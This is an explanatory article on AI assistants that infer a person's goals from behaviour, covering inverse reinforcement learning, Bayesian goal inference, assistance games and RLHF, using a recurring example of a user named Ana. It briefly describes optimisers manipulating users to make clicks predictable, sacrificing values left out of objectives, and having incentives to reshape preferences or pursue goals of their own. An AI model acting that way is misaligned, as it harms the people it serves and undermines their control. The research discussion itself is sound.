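# AI assistants that infer a person's goals from behaviour, and the errors that cannot be undone

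## What is an assistant that infers its principal's goals?

An assistant that infers its principal's goals is an AI system that acts for a person, the principal, without a complete statement of what that person wants. It observes what the principal says and does, estimates the goals behind it, acts on the estimate and revises it as more evidence comes in. Researchers have worked on such designs since the late 1990s, partly to make software more useful and partly in the hope of keeping very capable AI systems under human control.

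In most AI systems, by contrast, a designer writes down an objective, such as a score to maximise, and an algorithm searches for actions that achieve it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls this the standard model in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He argues that it fails outside the laboratory because people can rarely specify their objectives completely and correctly. In his main example, social media algorithms choose posts to maximise clicks. One effective way to do this, which nobody requested or ruled out, is to change users so that their clicks become more predictable.

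Hadfield-Menell (2021) gives a smaller example in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that Russell co-supervised. A coffee-making robot works from a written ranking of drinks based mainly on taste, cost and caffeine. It finds black-market growers who wreck the land they farm, and buys from them because nothing in the ranking counts against it. Hadfield-Menell also proves a general result for cases where the things a person cares about compete for the same resources and each brings diminishing returns. If a fixed objective leaves some of those things out, an optimiser will eventually reduce them as far as possible, because any resources it used on them could have raised its score instead. Greater capability makes this worse, since a better optimiser finds more of the gaps. He also shows that the loss can be avoided if the person can keep revising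 the objective as the world changes. Inference is attractive partly because it could allow this kind of revision without anyone having to rewrite the objective.

### Ana, and three kinds of evidence

Suppose Ana is thirty-five when she gives an assistant access to her mail, bank accounts and calendar, and she keeps it for thirty years. It answers routine letters, pays bills, moves money into savings and books the dentist. From time to time, the company that supplies it replaces the underlying model. Ana could try to write an objective for it ("pay everything on time and don't let me miss anything important"), but nearly everything would depend on the meaning of "important", which she could not define.

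Ana could instead give instructions, such as "book the dentist for Tuesday". This is direct and takes little effort, but instructions cover only what she thinks of, and an assistant that always obeys will repeat her mistakes. Hadfield-Menell analyses a robot that follows orders and finds that if it obeys blindly, it can never do better than the person giving them. To improve on Ana's orders, the assistant must depart from some of them, which helps her only if it has a good understanding of what she wants.

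Ana could instead rate letters, either by scoring a finished one or by picking the better of two drafts. The great advantage of ratings over written rules is that she can recognise tact without being able to say what it consists of. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell describes labelled images as a language for specifying goals that large numbers of relatively unskilled people can write in cheaply. Ratings of letters are much the same. But a rating reflects only what the rater notices, so Ana may give a high score to a beautifully written letter that concedes a point and costs her money two years later. An assistant that simply maximises her ratings is also pursuing a fixed score again, with gaps of its own.

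Another source of evidence is ordinary behaviour, such as which messages Ana opens first, which invoices she queries, and whose appointments she will or won't move. Providing this evidence takes no extra effort from her, and it reflects trade-offs she has never put into words. It is the hardest of the three to interpret because a single act fits many motives. To infer goals from acts, the assistant needs a behavioural model, which is an assumed link between what a person wants and what the person does.

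The kinds of evidence overlap, since giving an order is also something Ana does. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) presents an assistant that infers a person's goal from instructions and actions together.

### The recipe and the principles

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reduced the approach to three steps in an essay republished on the AI Alignment Forum. The system observes what its user says and does, infers the user's preferences, and tries to make the world better according to those preferences, perhaps working alongside the user and asking clarifying questions. For Christiano, a large part of the appeal is that engineers can start now with small systems that people already want, deal with difficulties as they arise, and notice if inference falls behind the general abilities of AI. He also thinks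 the approach rests on an optimistic assumption that a person's real values can be separated from their mistakes. He thinks this assumption holds well enough for a confined task like driving from one place to another, but doubts that it holds for designing a city or running a company.

Russell's version takes the form of three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
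2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell's (2017) conference slides used "values" where later versions of the principles use "preferences". "Preferences" is the broader term, since it includes Ana's dislike of early appointments, which is hardly a value. The LessWrong essay *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead* points out that the principles are advice to researchers and developers, not rules to code into the machine.

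The proposal is distinctive because the assistant starts out uncertain about what the person wants. Russell points out that this uncertainty averages out of the problem unless further evidence can arrive. For example, an assistant might put the chance that Ana wants to accept an invitation at 60 per cent. If accepting is worth 10 to her when she wants to go and −10 when she doesn't, and declining is worth 0, the average value of accepting is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. The assistant therefore accepts, just as it would if its objective gave the invitation a fixed value of 2. If it can ask her first, it will accept only if she wants to go, and the expected value rises to 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, which subtracts 1 for the interruption. For Russell, the main difference between the standard model and his own is therefore that information about preferences keeps flowing from person to machine while the machine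 is running.

### The basic vocabulary

Researchers describe these assistants using terms from the mathematics of sequential decisions. A *state* is everything about the current situation that affects what can happen next or how good things are. For Ana's assistant, that includes the unread mail, the bank balance and the date. An *action* is something the assistant or Ana can do in a state, such as paying a bill or leaving it for tomorrow. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action (or a set of probabilities over actions) for every state. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state and action. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones.

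A *belief* is a set of probabilities over what the assistant cannot see directly. The most important of these hidden things is Ana's reward function. Hadfield-Menell treats it as a part of the state that the assistant never observes but can learn about from her actions. The *inferred objective* is the assistant's current estimate of that function.

An assistant that assigns probabilities to a person's possible goals can take all of them into account, rather than acting only on its best guess. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* compares two ways of acting on these probabilities. One method draws a single goal at random, in proportion to its probability, and follows the best plan for it. The other picks the action that does best on average across all the goals. Averaging was safer when the quickest route to the most likely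 goal would have put another likely goal out of reach, because it kept both reachable. In one puzzle where the inference was wrong, however, averaging failed, while drawing a goal at random sometimes helped the person by luck. Keeping several goals in mind therefore helps only if they include the person's actual goal and the assistant gives it enough probability.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of inferring what people want from what they do appeared first in economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers' preferences through their purchases, an approach known as revealed preference. Russell brought a related question into AI in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) stated it precisely. Inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL, is the problem of finding the reward function that a given optimal behaviour optimises. Ordinary planning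 goes the other way, from reward function to behaviour. Ng and Russell argued for learning the reward function, rather than copying the behaviour, because it is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a phrase quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. If Ana's bank closes the branch she has always visited, knowing what she went there for is more useful than a copy of her habits. Ng and Russell also found that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, which is still a problem for the field.

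IRL estimates a person's goals but doesn't determine how to help. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) adds an assistant to the model. In its hidden-goal decision problems, a person picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to find. The assistant sees the situation and everything the person does, but not the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant may always choose to do nothing. Fern and colleagues proved that computing the best possible help is intractable in general, even in a world without chance events. However, approximate methods substantially reduced the user's work in two game-like environments and in a tool for navigating folders on a desktop computer. These results are encouraging for small tasks, but the model assumes that the goal comes from a known list and stays the same until the episode ends. Neither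 assumption holds over Ana's thirty years.

Hadfield-Menell's thesis connects this work to the economics of principals and agents, in which an employer has to motivate an employee who has interests of his own. He and his colleagues model the person and the machine as two players who share one reward function that only the person knows, a set-up called an assistance game. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still uses this set-up, with an objective that the human knows and the robot at first does not. Russell notes that, unlike an employee, the robot has no interests of its own. That is true in the model by assumption, but a trained system may pursue something other than its principal's good. It is therefore worth distinguishing the inferred objective (what the assistant estimates that Ana wants) from the *assistant's own goal* (what it actually pursues).

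### How much of a person to learn

Proposals differ in how much they expect the assistant to infer. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano describes two ends of the range. A narrow learner infers the immediate aims behind a person's behaviour, for example that Ana wants an appointment on Tuesday and would rather not inconvenience anyone. It may correct errors that she would recognise as errors, but it does not pursue very different short-term aims on the assumption that they serve her deeper values. An ambitious learner infers what she wants over the very long run, well enough to keep pursuing it if she died tomorrow. Over months and years, it might do things she would never have thought of.

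Ambitious learning is more appealing in theory but much harder. People give inconsistent answers even to simple questions about how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and Christiano suspects that in many such cases there is no single thing that counts as "what I want". The system would also have to extend its estimate to situations no one has yet faced. Narrow learning looks more feasible, but it may not be enough, because a sufficiently capable machine could make far better long-term plans than humans can, and people will want to use those plans.

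Christiano thinks narrow learning can do more than critics allow. A system could narrowly learn aims such as "remaining in effective control of the AI systems I deploy" and understanding better what one wants. An assistant could also help a person think through a question by removing mistakes the person would recognise, without needing to know what conclusion the person should reach. People with good short-term help may also form sophisticated long-term plans themselves. He admits that the relation between the narrow problem and the larger one is poorly understood.

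The line between a narrow task and a long-term goal blurs over thirty years. Moving a sum into Ana's savings at the end of the month is a narrow task, but 360 such transfers determine how she will live when she is old. An assistant that only tried to get each month's transfer right will have shaped her old age without anyone discussing it.

### Where mistranslation enters

A mistranslation is a mismatch between what the principal values and the objective or concepts that the assistant derives from it. It can arise when the assistant infers an objective from behaviour. In another version of Hadfield-Menell's coffee robot story, the robot watches its owner choose a drink each morning and learns to correct mistakes the owner makes when sleepy. The owner likes rich drinks but sometimes orders a lighter one to stay within a weekly calorie budget. The robot cannot see the budget, so it classes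 the light orders as mistakes and starts to serve only rich drinks. Ana's assistant could make the same kind of error when she leaves letters from her pension fund unopened for weeks. She may not care about the pension, or she may care a good deal and find the letters frightening.

Mistranslation can also occur when the assistant's concepts differ from the person's. Suppose an assistant correctly infers that Ana puts family first. Ana counts the neighbour who brought her up as family, but the assistant identifies family by surnames and address-book labels, so it turns down the neighbour's invitation in favour of a cousin's. The coffee robot has a similar problem: it has no concept of a calorie budget, so it can only explain the light orders as mistakes. Hadfield-Menell shows that a robot whose model lacks something the person cares about can keep choosing badly some of the time, however much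 data it collects.

Finally, an objective that is right today may be wrong later. Russell lists the plasticity of human preferences among the open problems of his approach. The philosophical problem is how to decide for someone whose preferences change over time, and the practical one is how to make sure that the machine has no incentive to change those preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. An assistant that understood Ana perfectly when she was thirty-five may still be acting on that understanding when she is fifty. The assistant changes too. Each time the supplier replaces the model, the new one has to work out Ana's wishes from whatever record the old one left, and some information may be lost.

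## How does an assistant work out a goal from what a person does?

Goal inference is planning in reverse. For each goal Ana might have, the assistant predicts how someone with that goal would act, then checks which prediction best fits what she did. The procedure has four steps.

1. List the candidate goals and give each one a starting probability, its *prior*.
2. For each goal, work out the value of every action open to the person, meaning the total reward she can expect if she takes it and carries on sensibly afterwards.
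3. Use the behavioural model to turn these values into a probability for each action. The probability of the action she actually took is the *likelihood* of that goal.
4. Multiply each prior by its likelihood and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule. The new probabilities, the *posterior*, serve as priors for the next observation.

Most of the difficulty lies in the third step, which contains the assistant's theory of how people choose. The simplest theory is that people always take the best action, but it is too brittle to use. If Ana clicks the wrong button once, the goal she really has gets a likelihood of zero, and no later evidence can bring it back. Most researchers therefore assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, so that they choose better actions more often but not always:

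P(action given goal) = exp(β × value of the action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

The number β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, whatever her goal. As β grows, she takes the best action almost every time. She is exp(β × difference) times as likely to take the better of two actions as the worse, where the difference is between their values. Serious mistakes are therefore rarer than minor ones, which is roughly true of people.

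### A worked example

Suppose colleagues keep offering Ana a choice between a meeting on Friday afternoon and one on the following Monday. The assistant considers two possible goals, which it treats as equally likely at first. Under goal A, she wants to keep her Friday afternoons free, and Monday is worth 1 more to her than Friday. Under goal B, she wants to have meetings as early as possible, and Monday is worth 1 less to her than Friday. Ana picks Monday.

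With β = 1, a person with goal A picks Monday with probability e / (e + 1), or about 0.73, and a person with goal B picks it with probability 0.27. Because the goals started level, belief in A rises to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.27) = 0.73. If she picks Monday a second time, it rises to 0.88, and after a third time to 0.95. Other values of β give other results:

| Assumed β | Belief in A after one choice | After two | After three |
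|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.9999 |

Each choice of Monday multiplies the odds on A by exp(β), so one choice at β = 3 shifts the odds as much as three choices at β = 1. Ana does the same thing in every row, so the assistant is more confident in the bottom row only because it assumes she is more rational.

If the assumed β is too high, the assistant becomes too confident. Suppose Ana has goal B and chooses with β = 1. She will pick Monday 27 per cent of the time, perhaps because she is tired or clicks carelessly. If the assistant assumes β = 3, it calculates that she would slip this way less than 5 per cent of the time, so a single slip leaves it 95 per cent sure of the wrong goal. The calculation also treats the three choices as separate pieces of evidence. If Ana avoided three Fridays for a reason unrelated to A or B, such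 as having a builder in her flat that month, the assistant has counted that one reason three times.

Researchers often set β by hand or estimate it on tasks where they already know the person's goal. Estimating it together with the goal is harder, because doubling every value in the formula has the same effect as doubling β.

### From two goals to a reward function

Real problems rarely have only two possible goals. In IRL, the unknown is usually a reward function made of weighted features. For a train journey, the features might be price, duration and number of changes, and the assistant has to work out how much weight Ana gives to each. Many sets of weights fit the same journeys, and the main families of IRL methods differ in how they choose among those sets and how they allow for mistakes.

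*Max-margin* methods look for the weights under which the observed behaviour beats every alternative by the widest gap. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng developed the idea in 2004, and Nathan Ratliff and colleagues refined it in 2006 by requiring a larger gap from alternatives that differ more from the demonstration. Abbeel and Ng also showed that a learner can do well without finding the true weights. If Ana cares only about price, duration and changes, and the journeys the learner books match hers on the average of each, they are worth about as much to her as her own, whatever her weights are. Max-margin methods treat the person's behaviour as a standard of good performance. They can tolerate some departures from that standard, but they do not explain why people depart from it or measure how certain the answer is.

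*Maximum-entropy* IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, also matches the averages. Many probability distributions over journeys do so, and the method selects the most spread-out of these, so that it adds no further assumptions. When actions have predictable results, this distribution is the Boltzmann formula applied to whole sequences of actions, with β absorbed into the scale of the reward. The model allows for mistakes, so the method can learn from someone who is only good on average. Ziebart and colleagues tried it on the recorded routes of taxi drivers. In its usual form, the method still returns a single best-fitting reward function.

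*Bayesian* IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, keeps the whole range of possible reward functions and updates the probability of each, as in the Friday example. There are infinitely many of them, so the algorithm draws a sample in which more probable ones appear more often. The advantage is that the posterior shows how much uncertainty remains. If Ana has never had to choose between a cheap journey and a direct one, the posterior for that trade-off stays wide. The drawback is that the method takes a lot of computation, because the algorithm must solve the planning problem again for each new candidate.

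Cognitive scientists arrived at much the same calculation while studying how people infer one another's goals. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed volunteers animations of a figure moving through a maze towards one of several marked objects. The volunteers judged which object the figure was heading for, and their answers closely matched a Bayesian model that assumed the figure planned its route roughly rationally. In one experiment, a version of the model that let the figure change its goal on the way matched the answers better than a version with a fixed goal.

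The Boltzmann formula treats mistakes as random slips, independent of one another. In 2020 Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues replaced it with a planner that can do only a limited amount of thinking at a time. It searches ahead, acts on the partial plan and then searches again. Suppose Ana books a cheap flight that lands after the last train to her hotel. If the assistant assumes that she planned the whole trip before booking, the booking is evidence that she did not want to reach the hotel that night. If it assumes that she plans a step or two at a time, the booking is an oversight, and the assistant can still infer where she wants to go and warn her about the train. Inferring goals from failing plans is particularly useful for an assistant because those are the plans people need help with.

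### Language models as a source of hypotheses

In all these methods, someone has to write the list of goals or features beforehand, and a goal missing from the list can never gain probability. Language models partly solve this problem because, given a description of a scene, they can suggest what a person in it might be trying to do.

In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. They track the person's goal with a particle filter, an algorithm that maintains a changing set of weighted guesses. A language model proposes new goals, such as "open the oven", from a description of the scene and the goals that the person has already completed or rejected. The system queries the model many times in parallel and groups the answers that mean the same thing. It stops when it estimates a 95 per cent chance that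 another proposal would repeat one it already has, and it drops goals that were proposed only once. Each remaining goal's starting weight is its share of the remaining proposals.

The system then uses the person's joystick input as evidence. For each goal, it compares the direction the person is pushing with the direction the robot would move if it were pursuing that goal. The likelihood is proportional to exp(β × (similarity + 1)), where similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. This is the Boltzmann formula with agreement in direction used in place of value.

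Fu and colleagues also guard against overconfidence by capping every weight at 0.95. In the Friday example with β = 1, three contrary choices would bring a belief of 0.95 back to about even, whereas without a cap Ana would need ten Fridays to undo ten Mondays. If the person's movements point away from every goal on the list, the robot selects none of them and returns full control to the person, and the language model takes this into account in its next proposals. Even when a goal's weight passes 0.8, the robot contributes only a tenth of the motion, so the person can always override it.

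Twelve people used the arm for household tasks on a table, with the particle filter, plain manual control and two earlier systems, SAPS and CASPER. SAPS blends the person's commands with those of a pretrained robot policy, and participants told SAPS their goal aloud. CASPER infers the goal with a language model that can process images, then carries out the task by itself. On tasks that the systems already had suitable training or skills for, the particle filter succeeded more often and took less time than SAPS or CASPER. On unfamiliar tasks, it reached 100 per cent success by the third attempt, against roughly 67 per cent for SAPS. Eleven of the twelve participants liked the particle filter best.

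However, it brought similar success and completion times to manual control, but people spent less time steering. On their first attempt at an unfamiliar task, they had to steer all the way because the robot had no skill for it yet. Fu and colleagues also put markers on the objects to let the robot identify them, so the study did not test what happens when the robot mistakes one object for another.

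Proposing goals and then computing a likelihood for each takes time. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a small language model to do the whole inference in a single pass. The model observes some behaviour and produces several guesses about the person's goal, with a probability q for each. Training rewards it according to this formula:

reward = sum of q × [log P(actions given goal) + log P(goal)] − sum of q × log q

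The first term is high when the guesses explain what the person did, and the second is high when the guesses are plausible to begin with. The entropy term is high when the model spreads its probability over several guesses. For any given set of guesses, the reward is highest when the model gives them the probabilities that follow from Bayes' rule. This means that nobody has to label the training data with people's true goals, which are hard to obtain.

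Zhang and colleagues tested MindZero in a small grid world, where a simulated person wants to put two of eight coloured objects together, and in a simulated household, where the person might be laying the table or loading the dishwasher. On two-choice questions about the grid world, MindZero raised the accuracy of a model with 4 billion parameters from 37.7 per cent, which is worse than guessing, to 95.0 per cent. The best off-the-shelf model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 83.7 per cent. On the household questions, MindZero's best score was 77.8 per cent. AutoToM, which does explicit Bayesian inference with the help of a language model, scored slightly higher, at 80.2 per cent, when it used Gemini 3 Flash. With a large open model, AutoToM scored 67.5 per cent and needed nearly ninety times as much computation as MindZero.

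The assistance tests are closer to what Ana needs, because a helper had to keep inferring the goal during the task. The table gives the speed-up in per cent, where 20 means that the person would have taken 20 per cent longer without help.

| Model behind the helper | Grid world | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen3 model, untrained | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| The same kind of model with MindZero training | 23.0 | 19.1 |
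| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0 | 17.7 |

In the grid world, the large models changed their predictions so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked anything up. Zhang and colleagues ran them without their slower reasoning modes, because the help had to come in real time.

In the household tests, the speed-up fell from 19.1 to 10.3 per cent when the model produced only a single best guess, and to 5.2 per cent when training omitted the entropy term. Both results support considering several possible goals at once. Removing the plausibility term reduced the speed-up less, but without it the model could guess a goal that includes every object in the flat, which would explain almost any action. In the household tests, this term relies on a language model to rate how plausible each goal is, which puts people with unusual goals at a disadvantage.

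The grid world is easier than it looks because its simulated people fitted the standard behavioural model unusually well. Apart from some random moves, they chose their moves by the Boltzmann formula with a very high β. A study with twelve students in the simulated household is better evidence. MindZero sped the students up by 19.7 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash by 23.4 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The untrained small model sped them up by 2.6 per cent. Even in this study, every task belonged to one of a few types that the model had information about in advance.

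An action also depends on what the person believes. If Ana travels to a bank branch that has closed, she may not know it has closed, and an assistant that assumes she does will look for a stranger reason for her trip. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests this in simulated homes. A robot watches continuously and should step in only when a false belief or an unstated goal is blocking someone, for example when a man is looking for an apple that is no longer where he thinks it is. The paper's system, MindClaw, records the facts separately from what each person believes. It reached a precise-intervention rate of 36.63 per cent and a task accuracy of 14.36 per cent, while vision-language models used directly stayed below 12.05 per cent and 3.80 per cent respectively. Working out when a person needs help is evidently much harder than speeding up a task already under way.

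### User models built from computer use

Ana's assistant would mostly see her mail and her screen. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns such records into short statements about the user, for instance that she probably travels often. Each statement has a confidence score and a rate at which it goes out of date. When new evidence arrives, the system retrieves related statements, and a language model rewrites them and their scores. This process imitates Bayesian updating without computing any likelihoods.

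Eighteen people ran the system on their last 200 emails and judged 76 per cent of a sample of its statements to be true, including all of those with the highest confidence. In a second test, five people let the system observe their screens for five days and judged 79 per cent of the sampled statements to be true.

These figures are less impressive than they sound, because it is easy to say true things about a person. Simpler versions of the system, which could not retrieve earlier statements, scored 73 and 74 per cent on email. Retrieval mainly improved calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Shaikh and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A perfect score is 0, and giving every statement a probability of 50 per cent scores 0.25. The full system scored 0.17 on email, against 0.36 without retrieval.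 But giving every email statement a probability of 76 per cent would have scored about 0.18, and on screen data the system scored 0.28, worse than always giving 50 per cent. Most of the error came from too little confidence in true statements, which is safer than too much confidence in false ones. There were exceptions, such as when the system took a phishing email as evidence of one participant's interests, with fairly high confidence.

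Another way to test a user model is to compare its predictions with what the user does next. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) does this with a month of phone screenshots from 20 people, about 1,800 hours of use. Its model, LongNAP, receives a person's last 16 actions, searches its notes on that person's past behaviour and predicts the next 8, which cover roughly two minutes. A language model then scores from 0 to 1 how well the prediction matches what happened. After two weeks of training on one person, LongNAP averaged 0.38 on later data, against 0.27 for the best baseline, a version of Gemini that could look up the person's earlier actions. A score of at least 0.5 means that a prediction got the main actions right but might miss details. LongNAP reached that score on 17.1 per cent of all its predictions and 25.9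 per cent of its most confident ones.

This is impressive given how many things a person might do next on a phone, but an assistant that acted on such predictions would usually be wrong. Good predictions also need not reveal a person's goals. A model could correctly predict that Ana will leave her next pension letter unopened without having any information about whether she is indifferent or afraid.

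*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes Tempo, a system that tries to infer the reasons for a person's behaviour. Tempo groups what happens on screen into actions, actions into recurring activities, and activities into long-term personal goals, such as staying close to family while living abroad. Users first fill in a short questionnaire about their lives. They can later edit the inferred goals, and the system treats their edits as constraints on its next inferences.

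Fourteen people tried Tempo for a week and rated 80 per cent of the goals it inferred as at least somewhat accurate. Versions without the questionnaire or the layered structure did almost as well, at 79 per cent. The questionnaire had a larger effect on how many goals reflected people's priorities, raising the share from 73 to 87 per cent. This suggests that a few answers from Ana could reveal priorities that a week of watching her screen would not.

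The system also made mistakes because it sometimes inferred too much from the questionnaire. One participant objected that they were "not pivoting to a career as a software engineer". Work was over-represented because people did more of it on the computers that Tempo observed. It is unclear how well the ratings check the inferred goals. Sapkota and colleagues report that several participants accepted goals without looking at the evidence, and one who could tell that a goal was wrong did not know the right one.

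### How RLHF compares

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard step in training chat assistants, also infers a reward function from human choices. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score, using this rule:

P(rater prefers x to y) = exp(score of x) / (exp(score of x) + exp(score of y))

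This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 and two actions. An answer that scores 1 point higher should win 73 per cent of the time, as in the Friday example. Finally, developers train the language model to produce answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

RLHF uses the same behavioural model, so it also allows for random mistakes but not consistent ones. If raters regularly prefer a confident answer to a correct one, the reward model will reward confidence.

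The methods differ in other respects. A rater directly judges the two answers, so nobody has to model a plan behind the choice, whereas Ana's choice of a Monday meeting makes sense only given what she wants to do with her Friday. RLHF normally produces one reward function instead of a range of candidates with probabilities, and developers finish fitting it before Ana uses the assistant. The assistant can still infer her wishes from what she writes, but RLHF does not give it an explicit belief about them to update.

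The choices also come from other people. Suppose half the raters always prefer blunt letters and half always prefer gentle ones. The reward model will give both kinds the same score, as if the raters were indifferent. If Ana strongly prefers blunt letters, her assistant will have to learn that from her.

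## What changes when the assistant must help while still learning the goal?

An assistant that works alongside Ana must start helping her before it has finished learning what she wants. It has to book her train before it has learned how much she minds changing trains, and the booking affects what she does next and therefore what the assistant can learn. Ana may also behave differently because she knows the assistant is learning from her.

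Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons why plain inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does not cover this situation. First, if the owner wants coffee every morning, a robot that learned the owner's reward function and adopted it as its own would try to get coffee for itself. They fix this by making the owner's satisfaction the robot's objective. Second, IRL assumes the person acts as if the robot were not there, which leaves out teaching. Making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach the task, because it doesn't show where the spare coffee is or what happens if the pot stays on the heat.

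### The assistance game

Their solution is the assistance game, which has these parts:

- a set of states, S
- a set of actions for the person, A_H, and another for the assistant, A_R
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after the two players act
- a set of possible goal parameters, Θ, one of which, θ (theta), is the person's actual goal
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both actions and θ
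- a starting distribution over states and goals, which both players know
- a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

For Ana's train journeys, θ could be the weights she gives to price, duration and changes. She knows θ and the assistant does not. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and then see what the other did. The best pair of policies maximises the expected value of

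sum over all steps t of γ^t × R(state, Ana's action, assistant's action; θ)

Ana and the assistant share this total as their score, although the assistant never sees the reward. Because they share it, nobody has to add a separate bonus for learning or teaching. The assistant can help Ana more once it learns what she wants, which raises the score for both of them, so Ana also gains by showing the assistant what she wants.

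The definition makes the strong assumptions that θ stays the same for the whole game and that Ana knows it exactly, although people often discover what they like only by trying it.

### Why solving the game is a planning problem

When two players each have private information, finding their best joint policy is, in general, extremely hard, because each has to reason about what the other has seen. An assistance game is easier because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which a single planner acts on its belief about the part of the state it cannot see.

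Imagine a coordinator who sees everything that Ana and the assistant both see, but not θ, Ana's goal. At each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives Ana a rule, such as "if you care most about price, pick the slow train; otherwise, pick the direct one". Ana knows her goal, so she can follow the rule. The coordinator can achieve anything the two players could achieve together, and θ is the only information hidden from it.

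So at least one best pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about θ. If the model were right about Ana, her assistant would not need thirty years of her mail to act well. Its supplier could also replace the AI model it runs on without loss, provided the new one was given the same belief.

The planning problem can still be very large. If Ana has three possible actions and there are ten possible goals, the coordinator has 3^10, or 59,049, rules to choose from at every step. The solution also assumes that Ana and the assistant have agreed on their policies beforehand, an assumption that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept is unrealistic.

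In most practical work, researchers therefore fix a model of how the person behaves and look for the assistant's best response to it. Rohin Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that this is also a POMDP, in which the person is part of the environment. An assistant that solves it considers what it will know later. It can start with work that is useful under every likely goal and leave the rest until Ana's behaviour or her answer to a question narrows the possibilities.

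### Paperclips, staples and teaching

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show why a person should sometimes act differently when an assistant is learning. A person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees this choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

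Suppose θ is 0.49, so that a paperclip is worth 0.49 and a staple 0.51. If the person were working alone, she would make two staples. But a robot that expects her to act as if she were alone would learn from this only that θ is below 0.5. It would take the average of the values from 0 to 0.5, which is 0.25, and make 90 staples, the best choice at that value. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each.

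| The person makes | Value of her items | The robot makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.10 on the robot's. In the best joint solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92 × (1 − θ), which equals 51 at the lower limit, when θ is 41/92. The same calculation for paperclips gives the upper limit, 51/92.

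An action is *pedagogic* if the person chooses it partly for what it teaches. A robot is *pragmatic* if it interprets an action on the assumption that the person may have chosen it to teach. In the example, when the person chooses one of each, a pragmatic robot infers that they are close to indifferent, while a robot that does not expect teaching infers that θ is exactly 0.5.

In this example, teaching mainly helps people who are nearly indifferent. Averaged over all values of θ, a person who ignores the robot's learning gets a total of 69, and the best joint solution adds only about 0.27. Most of the gain comes from the robot seeing the person's choice at all. Without that, it would make 50 of each every time, and the average total would be 51.5.

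Misunderstanding is harmless in this example because both kinds of robot respond to her choice in the same way, but it isn't always harmless. Suppose Ana pays more than usual for a quiet hotel because the assistant will book her next forty nights away and she wants to show it that noise matters to her. If the assistant takes the booking literally, it will overestimate how much she values quiet. If she was only in a hurry and the assistant assumes she was teaching it, it will learn something she didn't intend.

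Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task. The person first steers a robot around a grid where some places are worth more than others, then the robot moves on its own from a random starting point. If the person only wants reward, they go straight to the best place and stay there, so the robot learns little beyond where that place is, whereas a person who wants to teach visits the other good places too. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot had lower regret and estimated the reward more accurately when the person was teaching.

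Teaching worked best when the robot assumed that the demonstrator was fairly but not perfectly rational. If it assumed random behaviour, it learned nothing from the demonstration, and if it assumed perfection, many different reward functions predicted the same path. These simulated demonstrators had an advantage over Ana because they knew which inference algorithm the robot used.

### AssistanceZero

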